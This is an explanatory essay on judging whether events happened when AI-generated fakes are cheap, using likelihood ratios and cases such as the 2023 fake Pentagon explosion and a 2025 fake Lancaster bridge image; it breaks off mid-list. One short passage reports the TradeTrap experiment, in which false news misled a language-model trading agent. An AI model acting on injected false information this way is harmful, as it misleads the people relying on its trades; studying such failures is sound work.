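# Verifying that events happened when fake evidence is cheap

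## What it takes to show that an event happened

Editors, judges, police officers and engineers often have to decide whether something happened when they did not see it themselves. A post may report an explosion at a port, or a litigant may produce a recording of a threat. Each case involves an *event claim*, a statement that a certain thing happened at a certain place and time. For a long time, a video was strong evidence for such a claim. According to Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019), this was partly because faking a video took far more money and time than making a sketch or telling a lie. Generative AI has removed most of that expense and delay. Anyone can now type a description and get back *synthetic media*, which are pictures, video or sound wholly or partly made by an AI system. Synthetic media passed off as a genuine recording is usually called a *deepfake*.

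### Old practice, new price

People have faked photographs for almost as long as they have taken them. In 1869, after the trial of a man who sold double exposures as portraits of ghosts, a New York newspaper asked, "Who, henceforth, can trust the accuracy of a photograph?" In 1871, after the Paris Commune fell, the portrait photographer Eugène Appert sold faked pictures of atrocities by the Communards, the revolutionaries who had briefly governed the city. According to *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse* (Habgood-Coote, 2023), he photographed the streets, posed actors separately, replaced their heads with those of real Communards, and painted over the joins. He then labelled the prints with dates and names. In 1898, film-makers used toy boats to fake footage of naval battles in the Spanish-American War.

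Cruder methods need no special equipment. A person can slow down a video, hire a lookalike, or put a false caption on a real picture. *Miscaptioned footage*, which is genuine footage presented as showing a different event, place or date, remains one of the most common forms of visual deception.

AI has made convincing fakes cheaper and faster to produce, and it lets more people make them in larger numbers. Film studios could already produce lifelike false footage, but only slowly and at great expense. In 2018 a *New York Times* reporter used a free face-swapping program to put his own face on the actor Chris Pratt. *Deep Fakes* (Chesney and Citron, 2019) reports that he fed it 1,861 pictures of himself and 1,023 of Pratt, got a semi-realistic result, and needed an experienced helper to do better. Chesney and Citron, both legal scholars, correctly predicted that the ability would spread quickly,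 since it depends on knowledge rather than on a scarce material like plutonium. In the 2026 war between the United States and Iran, according to the Reuters Institute's *Trolling, memes and deepfakes* (2026), fake drone footage and fabricated satellite images often reached millions of viewers. Early in the Israel-Hamas war, deceivers had relied more on recycled and miscaptioned footage.

Habgood-Coote regards all this as a change of degree. He points out that American newspapers of the 1880s routinely retouched their pictures, and that readers came to trust press photography only after photographers had made "faker" an insult in their profession. On his account, people trusted the photographers' rules at least as much as the camera. He also argued that good deepfakes required skill and large sets of pictures. That was true of the clumsy examples he had in 2022 and no longer is, but his historical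 argument doesn't depend on it.

### Two questions that look like one

Whether a file is genuine and whether an event happened are different questions, and answering one does not settle the other. For example, a warehouse may have burned down at a port on Tuesday night even if a video of the fire is fake, and a genuine video may show a different fire.

| The file | The event | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
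| Genuine | Happened | A dock worker films the burning warehouse on Tuesday and posts the clip. |
| Fake | Happened | The warehouse burned but nobody filmed it, so someone who wants views generates a video of the fire. |
| Genuine but miscaptioned | Did not happen | Someone posts a five-year-old clip of a fire in another country as Tuesday's fire at the port. |
| Fake | Did not happen | The port had a quiet night, and someone generated the video to frighten people. |

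An investigator who examines only the file will reach the wrong conclusion about the event in two of these cases. If she shows that the video of the real fire was generated and stops there, she will report that there was no fire. If she finds no trace of manipulation in the five-year-old clip, she may report a fire that never happened. Unaltered footage can also mislead when the event was staged. Some of the 1898 war footage, for example, showed real horsemen in cavalry charges that the film-makers had arranged.

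Forensic scientists have long made a similar distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) separates hypotheses about the source of a trace (the victim left this stain) from hypotheses about activity (Smith stabbed the victim) and about the offence (Smith is guilty of manslaughter). A DNA match is evidence about the source, but even a perfect match doesn't show that the suspect ever visited the scene, since the material could have got there another way. Whether a video is genuine is also a question about its source, and it takes more evidence to show that the event happened.

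### How much a video is worth

In an influential account, *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020), the philosopher Don Fallis argues that fakes do harm by reducing the amount of information that videos carry. He compares this to the coloring of snakes, an analogy that Harris (2022) sets out at length in *Real Fakes*. Some harmless king snakes have nearly the same distinctive coloring as venomous coral snakes. Where both live, a predator learns less from the coloring than it would where only coral snakes have it, even though the coral snakes are no different.

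Probability theory makes the idea exact. The *likelihood ratio* of a piece of evidence is how many times more probable that evidence is if the event happened than if it did not:

likelihood ratio = Pr(evidence, if the event happened) ÷ Pr(evidence, if it did not)

A ratio of 1 means that the evidence is useless for deciding between the two possibilities. Anything above 1 favors the event, anything below 1 counts against it. To combine the ratio with what one believed beforehand, one uses Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds (the probability that the event happened divided by the probability that it did not):

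posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The numbers in this example are invented. An editor hears of an explosion at the port and, before seeing any footage, gives the report a 1% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 99. Then a convincing video appears. If the explosion happened, the probability of such a video appearing is 0.5. If it did not, someone would have had to fake the video, and the probability of one appearing is 0.001 when faking is hard and 0.1 when it is easy.

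| What the editor has | Combined likelihood ratio | Odds | Probability of an explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The report alone | – | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| A convincing video, when fakes are rare | 0.5 ÷ 0.001 = 500 | 500 to 99 | about 83% |
| The same video, when fakes are cheap | 0.5 ÷ 0.1 = 5 | 5 to 99 | about 5% |
| That video plus two independent items, each with a ratio of 20 | 5 × 20 × 20 = 2,000 | 2,000 to 99 | about 95% |

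The video could be identical in the second and third rows. The rows differ only in how often such a video appears when nothing has exploded. The two further items might be an entry in the harbor authority's log and a call from a resident who heard the blast and has not seen the video.

The result depends on the starting probability. If the editor had started at 20%, perhaps because a fire was already burning near a fuel store, the video would have raised her estimate to about 99% when fakes were rare and 56% when they were cheap to make. For this reason, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recommends trying a range of starting probabilities to see whether the conclusion holds.

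The figure of 0.1 doesn't hold for every sort of video either. Harris compares a clip of a politician uttering a slur with a clip of the same politician uttering a platitude. Both are equally easy to fake, but hardly anyone would bother to fake the platitude, so that clip remains decent evidence. He concludes that the damage to a video's value as evidence depends on how likely fakes of the relevant kind are to exist, which is close to what the bottom half of the ratio measures. A video can therefore lose value before anyone has made a fake of that kind.

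The strength of video evidence also depends on who presents it. In a later essay, *Why deepfakes pose less of a threat than many predict*, Harris argues that footage from a reputable news organisation is still powerful evidence, while the same footage from an anonymous account is weak. The likelihood ratio can reflect this difference because "a video exists" and "a broadcaster that checks its material has shown this video" are different pieces of evidence. Easily made fakes make the second more probable only if they get past the broadcaster's checks. Atencia-Linares (2022), in *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, goes further, replying to Fallis that the threat to knowledge might be negligible even if viewers mistake fakes for real footage more often. Whether it is negligible depends on the probabilities involved, which will differ between a national broadcaster's evening bulletin and a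 feed of unsigned clips in the first hour after an attack.

Missing evidence has a ratio too. Habgood-Coote borrows a familiar piece of reasoning from the philosopher Sandy Goldberg, that if something were true, we would have heard about it by now. Suppose a daytime explosion in a crowded harbor would bring a second video from a different phone within an hour 95 times in 100. If none appears in that time, the editor should divide her odds that the explosion happened by about twenty. The lack of a second video after only ten minutes, or from a remote site at night, should lower her odds much less.

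### A thousand copies of one clip

Multiplying ratios in this way is valid only if the items are independent, given the event or its absence. Reposts are not independent, because people share the first clip of the explosion after seeing it, whether or not there was an explosion. Each repost therefore has a ratio of about 1, and even a thousand of them leave the editor's estimate at 5%. If she mistook four reposts for four separate videos, each with a ratio of 5, she would arrive at 97%.

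The true ratio may even be a little below 1. Chesney and Citron cite a study of 126,000 news stories on Twitter, in which users were 70% more likely to retweet falsehoods than accurate news. They also describe the *information cascade*, in which people stop paying attention to what they know themselves, assume that others have checked, and pass the claim on. Each person who passes it on makes the claim look better supported to the next.

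Courts have also treated related evidence as independent. In the trial of Janet and Malcolm Collins for a 1964 robbery in Los Angeles, a mathematician multiplied the frequencies of the robbers' features, such as a beard, a mustache, a blond ponytail and a yellow convertible, and got a 1 in 12 million chance that a random couple would have them all. The jury convicted. California's Supreme Court reversed the verdict, partly because the features were not independent, since a man with a beard is more likely than other men to have a mustache. Separate recordings may not be independent either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two security cameras that point at one spot. If a lookalike of the defendant walks past the first, the second will probably record him too, so the recordings are not two independent proofs.

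Generative AI creates a problem that the two cameras do not have, because one person can now produce several consistent videos of the same invented explosion from different angles and post them from different accounts. Harris notes that agreement between clips would then indicate little. An investigator has to find out how each source got its information, since the number of files does not show whether they share an author.

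People are not very good at instinctively telling independent sources from one repeated source, though they can do it to some extent. In four experiments, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (*The Illusion of Consensus*, 2019) found participants equally confident in a conclusion whether the agreement behind it came from independent sources or from a single one. Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues (*Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, 2025) suspected that earlier studies had used too few repetitions. They showed people mock social media posts about genetically modified crops, in which different news outlets cited either a new expert each time or the same one repeatedly. Confidence rose about equally in both groups over the first few posts, then levelled off for those who saw the same expert and kept rising for those who saw new ones. A second experiment, with posts against the crops, had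 a similar result. The participants had an advantage, however, because every post named its expert, while a copied clip often reaches viewers without the name of whoever first posted it.

A Scottish criminal court cannot treat a crucial fact as proved on one witness's testimony alone, as *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) notes. The prosecution needs evidence from a second, independent source.

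### Three ways of checking

Investigators can examine a file's contents, trace its origin, or look for supporting evidence elsewhere. In most serious inquiries they do all three, but each method helps them answer a different question.

Examining the content means looking for flaws, such as inconsistent shadows or garbled lettering on a sign, or running a *detector*, software that estimates from the file itself whether AI made it. Detectors flag some real files as fake and miss some fake ones. At best, examination shows that a file is fake or altered. Finding no flaws does not show that the file is real, because a good fake has few to find. Examination also cannot catch a false caption on a genuine video, because the video itself has not been altered.

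*Provenance* is the record of where a file came from and what people have done to it since. In 2018 a doctored picture appeared to show Emma González, a survivor of the school shooting in Parkland, Florida, tearing up the US Constitution. The original, from a *Teen Vogue* video, showed her tearing up a shooting target. Chesney and Citron write that the fake was quick and easy to check because the original was already circulating widely and was still available at its source, though many people believed the fake anyway. At best, provenance establishes which device or account produced a file and when, and that the file has not changed since. It cannot rule out that the scene was staged. A missing record currently proves very little. Mahsa Alimardani of the human rights group WITNESS told the Reuters Institute that most phones do not sign pictures when they take them and most platforms do not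 show such records to users, so in the Iran war "provenance isn't yet a factor".

*Corroboration* is support from a source that does not depend on the first one. It bears directly on the event and works even when there is no file to examine. Russia's Internet Research Agency, a state-linked propaganda operation, once tried to convince Americans that a chemical disaster had struck Louisiana and that Ebola had broken out in Atlanta. Chesney and Citron write that neither story got far because they lacked evidence and the facts were easy to check. At best, corroboration leaves no sensible doubt that an event happened, even if the origin of a particular video remains unknown. Geolocation, the matching of features in a picture to maps and other imagery, helps connect a file to a place where an investigator can look for other evidence.

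Many of the experts the Reuters Institute interviewed considered basic reporting the best defense against fakes: being on the ground and talking to trusted sources. This kind of reporting is slow. Sam Dubberley, who runs the technology and investigations division at Human Rights Watch, said that fakes had not changed how his team investigates but that "it slows us down". Investigators can also lose access to corroborating evidence for reasons unrelated to AI. During the same war, commercial satellite companies restricted their images of the region, which had been one of investigators' main independent sources.

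### The liar's dividend

Fake evidence can lead people to believe in events that never happened. Chesney and Citron saw that it would also make real events easier to deny. They used the term *liar's dividend* for the advantage a person gains by calling genuine evidence fake when people know that fakes are common. Teaching people to doubt videos also makes them doubt genuine ones, so the dividend grows, as Chesney and Citron observed, "in proportion to success in educating the public about the dangers of deep fakes".

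In the worked example, the liar is asking everyone to use 0.1 instead of 0.001. That figure may be fair for videos in general, which makes the denial hard to dismiss. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* describes this denial as a descendant of an old courtroom tactic, the "some other dude did it" defense, and as especially troublesome where nobody can document who has handled a recording. Harris, following the philosopher Regina Rini, suggests that a politician who can dismiss footage also has less reason not to lie in the first place.

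People other than the accused also make such denials. After an American strike killed more than a hundred girls at a school in Minab, Iran, opposition media and accounts in the Iranian diaspora dismissed verified pictures of the casualties as AI-generated or recycled. Alimardani told the Reuters Institute that the accusers relied on impressions, such as the lighting being "too good", and that their claims had spread widely before investigators confirmed the pictures. Good lighting would be evidence of fakery only if it were more common in fakes than in genuine photographs of disasters, and the accusers offered no evidence of how common it is in either. Researchers have since run experiments on how well such denials work.

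A denial of this kind is aimed at a single file, so it is much less effective against a body of independent evidence. Suppose someone persuades the editor to throw out the explosion video. She still has the harbor log and the resident's call, each with a ratio of 20, and together they put the probability of an explosion at about 80%.

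## The false Pentagon explosion of May 2023

On the morning of May 22, 2023, a picture of black smoke rising beside a large building spread on Twitter, with captions placing it near the Pentagon, the headquarters of the US Defense Department in Arlington, Virginia. Nothing had exploded, but US share prices dipped for a few minutes, possibly the first time an AI-generated picture had moved a market. Although the picture looks crude by the standards of 2026, the hoax is useful to study because reporters recorded, almost to the minute, who posted what and how officials checked it.

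### Minute by minute

Most of the times given below come from The Day's *A tweet about a Pentagon explosion was fake. It still went viral*, a reprint of Washington Post reporting. The share prices come from CNN's *'Verified' Twitter accounts share fake image of 'explosion' near Pentagon, causing confusion*, by O'Sullivan and Passantino. Saliba's *How verified accounts helped make fake images of a Pentagon explosion* (2023) gives the time of the early tweet. The time of the post by RT, the Russian state broadcaster, is less certain because its source, NBC News Clone's *Fake picture of explosion at Pentagon spooks Twitter*, is a rewritten copy of an NBC report.

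| Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:42 | A Twitter account that calls itself a news organization posts the picture. |
| 9:30 | The US stock market opens. |
| 10:03 | RT posts "reports of an explosion near the Pentagon". |
| 10:06 | Walter Bloomberg, a headline account popular with traders, reports a large explosion, in text only. The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, is up 0.02% on the day. |
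| 10:09 | The S&P 500 is down 0.15%. |
| 10:10 | A captain in the Arlington fire department gets his first call about the reports. |
| 10:11 | Bloomberg Feed, an account posing as the news agency, posts the headline with the picture. The S&P 500 is positive again. |
| 10:17 | Walter Bloomberg posts that the account behind the report has deleted its tweet. |
| 10:24 | Walter Bloomberg relays a denial from a Pentagon spokesperson. |
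| 10:27 | The fire department posts that there is no explosion, and the Pentagon's police force passes the message on. |

Nobody has established where the picture came from. Saliba could not confirm that the 8:42 tweet was the first. The Los Angeles Times' *How a fake AI photo of a Pentagon blast went viral* (2023) traces the picture to a Facebook account that also posted about the QAnon conspiracy theory. WUSA9, a Washington television station, named a different Twitter account that posted it just after 9 a.m.

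Neither Bloomberg account had any connection with the real Bloomberg. Bloomberg Feed had fewer than 1,000 followers but carried a blue check mark, which Twitter had once given to accounts whose identity it had confirmed and by then sold for $8 a month. Walter Bloomberg had more than 650,000 followers, and its text-only headline had over 730,000 views by early afternoon. The official denial had 78,000 views by 4 p.m.

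The social analysis firm Cyabra told Saliba that about 3,785 accounts had mentioned the story, with no sign of coordination. Many were repeating one another. India's Republic TV reported the explosion on air, citing RT, which had cited only "reports". RT deleted its post within minutes according to Snopes, but after some hours according to Gizmodo (2023).

### The dip in share prices

Reports of the fall in the S&P 500 range from about 0.15% to 0.3%. The lower figure is CNN's reading at 10:09. AFP's *Fake image of a Pentagon explosion briefly goes viral* (2023) reports that the index was 0.29% below Friday's close at its lowest, and the Los Angeles Times reports a fall of about 0.3%. CNN may have taken its reading a few seconds before or after the low.

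The timing suggests that the hoax caused the dip, since the index fell just after accounts that traders follow had posted the headline. *Fake Image of Pentagon Explosion Briefly Sends Jitters Through Stock Market* (Marcelo, Associated Press, 2023) reports that gold and US Treasury bonds, which investors buy when they are frightened, also rose briefly. But a movement of a fraction of a percent is not unusual, and investors were already nervous that the government might default on its debt. Ruling out coincidence would require comparing the dip with the index's normal minute-to-minute movements, and none of these reports does so. The hoax probably caused at least part of the fall, but nobody has shown how much.

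The evidence that the picture itself caused the fall is weaker. It had been on Twitter for more than half an hour of trading before the index fell, and the 10:06 headline did not include it. ZeroHedge, a financial blog with 1.6 million followers, posted the picture shortly after the headline, so the picture may have contributed. Bloomberg Feed posted after the index had recovered, so it cannot have started the fall. Officials did not end the fall either, because the index recovered 13 minutes before the first denial in the table.

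A much larger figure went viral the same day, when the Kobeissi Letter, a financial newsletter, posted that the index had fallen 30 points, which "resulted in a $500 billion market cap swing" (quoted by WSB-TV). Fortune (2023) reported that the index's 9.5% rise that year had added $2.98 trillion, which implies a total value of about $34 trillion. A fall of 0.15% to 0.3% would therefore be a paper loss of roughly $50 billion to $100 billion, lasting a few minutes. The index stood near 4,200 that month, according to S&P Global's *U.S. Equities Market Attributes May 2023* (2023), so even a 30-point fall would be only about 0.7%, or $240 billion. The total approaches $500 billion only if the fall and the recovery are added together. *Big fake news about a large explosion at Pentagon moved markets*, by the broker XTB (2023), also showed a 30-point drop, but on XTB's own trading platform, and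 the reported index figures do not match it.

Adam Kobeissi, the newsletter's editor, told Marcelo that many such moves come from programs that trade on headlines within milliseconds. An analyst told AFP that the machines had probably "picked up on it", but that the fall was small for such alarming news. Neither offered trading records. Later accounts were less cautious. *AI versus AI in Financial Crimes and Detection* (2024) states as fact that automated systems bet against stocks and caused a "downward spiral", though its only figure is an 80-point fall in the Dow Jones index. An AI-written entry in the OECD's incident database, *AI-Generated Fake Pentagon Explosion Image Triggers Stock Market Crash* (2023), calls the dip a crash.

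Experiments show that false news can mislead an AI trader. *TradeTrap* (2025) tested a trading agent built on a language model by feeding it invented news about certain assets while leaving market prices unchanged. The agent overreacted to the invented crises and breakthroughs, fell behind an identical agent that had real news, and never fully caught up. The prices were fixed in advance, so the agent's trades could not move them, and the experiment cannot show whether many such agents would together drive a market down.

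Text alone has moved markets much further. In 2013 a false tweet about an explosion at the White House took 0.9% off the S&P 500, about $130 billion, according to *FaNDS* (2020). In April 2025 an account with about 1,100 followers posted that President Trump was considering a 90-day pause in tariffs. People couldn't check this claim by looking at a site, as they could with a reported explosion. Walter Bloomberg repeated it about two minutes later, followed by CNBC and Reuters. Michigan Public's *How a false X post about pausing tariffs* (2025) reports market swings of $2.4 trillion within ten minutes.

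### How officials and investigators knew

Nate Hiner, the fire captain who got the call at 10:10, had received no alert from his department's dispatch software, which notifies him when crews go out to a major incident. He checked a terminal that lists every active 911 incident in Arlington and found nothing near the Pentagon. He then searched Twitter for eyewitnesses and saw only the picture. By his account in The Day, it took him about five minutes to realize that the reports were false. He contacted spokesmen at the Defense Department and the Pentagon's police before posting the denial at 10:27.

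Hiner said that nothing in Arlington looked like the building in the picture. Hany Farid, a specialist in digital forensics at the University of California, Berkeley, told Marcelo that the windows did not match photographs of the Pentagon and that the grass and concrete faded into each other. He told CNN that the building and fence had structural mistakes that would not appear if someone had only added smoke to a real photograph. Nick Waters of the investigative group Bellingcat could not geolocate the picture because the place did not exist.

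These flaws discredited the picture but did not rule out a real explosion. Hiner's incident list was better evidence about the event because it did not depend on anything posted to Twitter. It would also have worked against a more convincing fake, and a hoaxer today could make one that shows the Pentagon accurately. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026), a review of recent image generators, warns that recognizable local details and legible signs can make an emergency picture more credible.

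No one has proven that AI made the picture, though the experts thought it likely. Renee DiResta, then at the Stanford Internet Observatory, said anyone experienced with Photoshop could have made it, and probably done better. Hiner could confirm that there was no explosion without knowing which program the hoaxer had used.

### The argument from silence

Waters also pointed out that there were "no other images, videos or people posting as first hand witnesses". The Pentagon is surrounded by roads and people with phones, so a large explosion there on a Monday morning should have produced many pictures.

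Suppose that after a real blast there would be only a 2% chance of seeing no second picture within 20 minutes. If there was no blast, seeing no second picture is almost certain, so the likelihood ratio is about 50 to 1 against an explosion. Someone who had thought an explosion as likely as not should now put its probability at about 2%. Someone who had been 90% sure, perhaps because she had felt her windows shake, should still put it at about 15%.

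The absence of a second picture becomes stronger evidence against a blast as time passes. As a simple model, suppose that after a real blast, a second picture is equally likely to arrive in each minute that none has yet appeared. The chance of having no second picture after *t* minutes is then e^(−*rt*), and a rate *r* of about 0.2 per minute gives 2% at 20 minutes. The last column adds a 50% chance that the network is down and nobody can post.

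| Minutes without a second picture | Chance of silence after a real blast | Weight against a blast | Weight if the network may be down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 68% | 1.5 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 |
| 5 | 38% | 2.7 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 |
| 10 | 14% | 7 to 1 | 1.8 to 1 |
| 20 | 2% | 50 to 1 | 2 to 1 |

In the first minutes, the absence of other pictures is very weak evidence against an explosion, and probably weaker than the table suggests, since people nearby may run before they film. If there may be a blackout, this evidence never exceeds 2 to 1 against an explosion, however long an investigator waits. Similarly, if she has a 10% chance of missing other pictures that are online, finding none can never count for more than 10 to 1.

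The weight of missing reports also depends on when the explosion supposedly happened. A trader who first saw the claim at 10:06 and assumed the explosion had just happened could not yet draw much from the lack of other reports. Anyone who had found the 8:42 tweet would have known that the supposed explosion was already 84 minutes old, and the lack of other reports over that time would have been strong evidence against it.

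### Remote places and invented witnesses

A real event may produce no second picture for hours if it happens at night or in a place where few people pass. This could be true of damage to a railway bridge after dark, such as the one in Lancaster, England, that a fake picture later showed as damaged. If a real event has only a 10% chance of producing a second picture within 20 minutes, the absence of one shifts the odds against the event by a factor of just 1.1.

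On March 10, during the 2026 Iran war, US energy secretary Chris Wright posted that the Navy had "successfully escorted an oil tanker" through the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route out of the Persian Gulf. *The fog of war is coming from inside the White House* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that most of the oil still getting through was on ships that had switched off their transponders, which broadcast a ship's position, so an outsider could conclude little from the lack of a tracking record. Wright soon deleted the post, and the White House confirmed that there had been no escort. His department blamed an "incorrectly captioned" video.

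US crude oil fell by as much as 19%, but the post cannot account for the whole drop because prices were already falling, according to Bloomberg's *US Didn't Escort Tanker Through Hormuz, Refuting Wright Post* (2026). The episode also shows why an official's word needs checking. Hiner had a live list of incidents covering the site in question, whereas the Energy Department does not run the Navy's ships.

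A hoaxer can also fake a second picture. If only one hoaxer in 1,000 did so, a second picture of the Pentagon explosion would favor a real blast by 0.98 ÷ 0.001, or 980 to 1. If half of them did, it would favor one by only about 2 to 1. The lack of a second picture would still be good evidence, at 25 to 1 against a blast, but a determined hoaxer would make sure to supply one.

The tools for making such images existed before the Pentagon hoax. In March 2023 Eliot Higgins, the founder of Bellingcat, used the image generator Midjourney to make a series of pictures of Donald Trump's arrest, which had not happened. He labeled them as AI-generated, and Fortune (2023) noted obvious errors, including a police utility belt on Trump. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* includes several later cases. In one, from 2024, Reuters debunked AI-generated images of airliners landing at a burning Beirut airport.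 In another, the authorities detained the publisher of a video of an invented bridge collapse in Chongqing, China, even though the post carried an AI label.

None of these reports describes matching views of the explosion from accounts posing as separate witnesses, which would be the hardest version of the hoax for an outsider to detect. Even those posts would not have put an incident on Hiner's terminal unless the hoaxer had also called 911.

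## A fake picture of bridge damage in Lancaster, and false reports to the police

The fire captain disproved the report of an explosion at the Pentagon from his desk, because he had a live list of every emergency in the county. Nobody keeps such a list for cracks in bridges, so if a picture of a broken bridge appears after midnight, the railway has to send someone to look and decide whether to stop the trains before that person reports back.

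On the night of Wednesday, December 3, 2025, a magnitude 3.3 earthquake shook Lancashire and the southern Lake District in north-west England. Nobody reported any damage. Then a picture spread on social media that seemed to show Carlisle Bridge, a railway bridge in Lancaster, with part of its wall gone and rubble on the ground. According to the fact-checking site Misbar (2025), Network Rail, the public body that runs Britain's railway infrastructure, learned of the picture at 00:30 and immediately stopped all trains over the bridge while engineers inspected it. The bridge was intact. 1News' *Trains cancelled over AI-manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge* reports that the stop lasted about an hour and a half and delayed 32 passenger and freight services.

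Most accounts of the case rely on one BBC report of December 5, *Trains cancelled over fake bridge collapse image*. A reporter the BBC sent to the bridge saw no damage. Someone also ran the picture through a chatbot, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Bridge Collapse Image Disrupts UK Rail Services*.

Nobody has shown how the hoaxer made the picture. *When a fake photo stops the trains* (2025), published two weeks later by the law firm CMS, says that the picture's origin is unverified and that the use of AI is only suspected. PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Photo of Damaged Bridge Temporarily Halts Rail Services* treats the use of AI as fact, but also reports that the British Transport Police knew about the picture and were not investigating it.

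Misbar writes that Network Rail stopped the line after "falling for" the hoax. The rail minister, Lord Hendy, instead told Parliament that Network Rail "treated it like any unsolicited and unconfirmed report", such as a phone call from a member of the public (reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Railways*, 2025). The minister had an interest in making the response look deliberate, but even a controller who thought the picture was probably fake would have had good reason to stop the trains.

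### When a doubtful report is worth acting on

Stopping the trains costs some amount *C*, whatever the state of the bridge. Letting them run costs nothing if the bridge is sound, and some much larger amount *L*, on average, if it is damaged. If *p* is the probability of damage, then letting them run costs *p* × *L* on average, and the railway should stop them when

*p* × *L* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* ÷ *L*

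Suppose that stopping the trains costs £20,000, and that running them over a damaged bridge would cost £50 million on average, including deaths, injuries and repairs. The threshold for stopping is then a 0.04% chance of damage, or one in 2,500. A controller who is 99.9% sure that the bridge is fine should still stop the trains.

Both sums are invented, but *C* can be roughly checked against Network Rail's figures for trespassing on the tracks, which the rail minister gave in reply to Moylan in *Written Question*. There were 13,921 incidents in 2025/26, and they caused delays costing an estimated £85.5 million, or about £6,100 per incident. Closing a main line for an hour and a half probably costs more than the average trespassing incident. But few passengers travel at that time of night, and a rail expert told the BBC that sleeper and freight trains normally run slowly enough to make up lost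 time. If the same picture had appeared during the morning rush, *C* might have been £200,000, and the threshold 0.4%.

*L* is harder to estimate because not every damaged bridge would derail a train. If a cracked wall led to disaster only one time in ten, the average loss would be £5 million and the threshold would again rise to 0.4%. The rule also assumes that the inspectors will find any damage there is.

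To use the threshold, the controller needs an estimate of *p*. An earthquake of this size rarely harms a bridge, so suppose that before seeing the picture she put the probability of serious damage at one in 100,000. Suppose also that there would be a 50% chance of such a picture appearing within the hour if the bridge were damaged, and a 1% chance of someone faking one if it were sound. The likelihood ratio is therefore 50, which raises her estimate to about 0.05%. At £20,000 a stop, that is just high enough to justify stopping the trains, even though the bridge is almost certainly fine.

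The earthquake made the picture more credible, as the hoaxer presumably intended. Without an earthquake, damage would have been even less likely, and the same picture might have left the controller well below the threshold. But people had felt the ground shake, and Network Rail would have looked very careless if it had ignored a report that turned out to be true.

The railway can also slow trains down instead of stopping them. Lord Hendy's answer lists "caution trains" among the railway's standard responses, which means telling drivers to go slowly and be ready to stop. This disrupts traffic less than a full stop but protects less well, since a slow train can still fall through a hole that the driver sees too late. While the controllers restrict traffic, according to the same answer, staff go to the site and others check driver reports, CCTV and sensors on the structure, all at the same time.

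### Looking at the bridge instead of the picture

A railway that expects more hoaxes could try to recognize fakes better with a detector, or make inspections cheaper with a camera. The following table compares the two for every 100 alarming pictures. The £20,000 and £50 million come from above, and the other numbers are invented. The detector recognizes 90% of fakes and wrongly dismisses 5% of genuine pictures. The camera costs £500 per use, mostly from short delays, and gives a clear view nine times out of ten. Otherwise, the railway stops the trains and sends someone to inspect the bridge.

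| Policy | Average cost if 1 picture in 100 shows real damage | Average cost if 1 in 1,000 does |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore all the pictures | £50 million | £5 million |
| Stop trains and inspect every time | £2 million | £2 million |
| Stop only if the detector does not call the picture fake | £2.7 million | £450,000 |
| Look through a camera first | £250,000 | £250,000 |

When one picture in 100 is real, using the detector costs more than stopping every time. For every 100 pictures, it avoids about 89 unnecessary stops, which saves £1.8 million, but its 5% chance of dismissing the real damage costs £2.5 million on average. The detector would be worth using only if it dismissed fewer than about 3.6% of genuine pictures. It does much better when real damage is rarer, though the camera is still the better option.

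A perfect detector would be cheaper than the camera in this model. But the model overstates the usefulness of detectors because it leaves out miscaptioned photographs of other bridges and fake pictures of real damage. A camera on the bridge would help with both, and also with reports made by phone with no picture.

Cameras may not show cracks on the far side of a pier, and they may show little at night, when the Lancaster alarm came. Strain gauges or tilt sensors can work in the dark, but someone has to install them before the alarm, and Britain has many bridges. On a quiet line that seldom gets a false report, it may be cheaper to have someone nearby who can drive to the bridge and check it with a flashlight.

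### Repeated and deliberate hoaxes

The rule's main weakness is that it treats each alarm separately. Network Rail's spokesperson complained that such hoaxes add "to the high workload of our frontline teams". An engineer inspecting a sound bridge in Lancaster cannot inspect a flooded embankment somewhere else, so *C* should include the work he would otherwise have done. He may also inspect less carefully after many hoaxes.

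A hoaxer can make such a picture for almost nothing, but each stop costs the railway thousands of pounds. CMS asks who should bear the cost of precautionary shutdowns and refunds, which at present hardly ever falls on the hoaxer. Anyone who knew that the railway stopped for every picture could close lines at will. Oxley, writing in the newspaper City AM (*How AI hoaxes could move markets*), sees the Lancaster picture as a sign of an emerging threat and asks what else such scams might do. Nothing suggests that the Lancaster hoaxer wanted more than attention, but someone with a grudge, or a bet against a company's shares, could copy the method.

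Frequent hoaxes also make each picture weaker evidence. Suppose the chance of a fake appearing after an earthquake when the bridge is sound rises from 1% to 5%. The likelihood ratio falls from 50 to 10, and the controller's estimate falls from 0.05% to 0.01%. That is below the threshold of 0.04%, so she should let the trains run. Her reasoning would be correct, but she would eventually send a train over a damaged bridge. A saboteur could cause this by posting fakes for a few weeks.

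She could require stronger evidence before acting on pictures from unknown accounts, while still acting readily on reports from drivers and track workers. This would prevent many stops, but the first person to notice a collapsed wall may well be a stranger walking a dog. Making inspection cheaper would be better. If a camera check costs £500, it is worth doing whenever the probability of damage exceeds 0.001%, so she can keep checking even after fakes have become five times as common.

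### Pictures of intruders

False reports to the police carry a different risk, because someone can get hurt when officers respond. In the fall of 2025, a prank spread on TikTok in which people used AI to add a stranger, usually a homeless man, to a photograph of their own home. They sent the picture to a parent or partner to see their reaction, and some recipients called the police.

On October 8, 2025, a woman in North Bethesda, Maryland, texted her husband a picture of a man on their couch and told him that the man had forced his way in. The husband called 911 and drove home. About eight marked police cars responded with lights and sirens, according to a court document quoted by The Banner, while Fox 5 DC's *Maryland woman to donate $1,000 to police after faking home invasion* (2026) reports half a dozen. The first officers found her unharmed on the couch, next to a phone on a tripod, and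 told their colleagues to slow down. Prosecutors charged her with two counts of making false statements. The Banner reports that in August 2026 they agreed to drop the charges if she gave the county police $1,000.

Similar calls came from many places:

- In Round Rock, Texas, officers went to two hoaxes in one weekend, according to the City of Round Rock's *Viral social media trend causing misuse of emergency services*.
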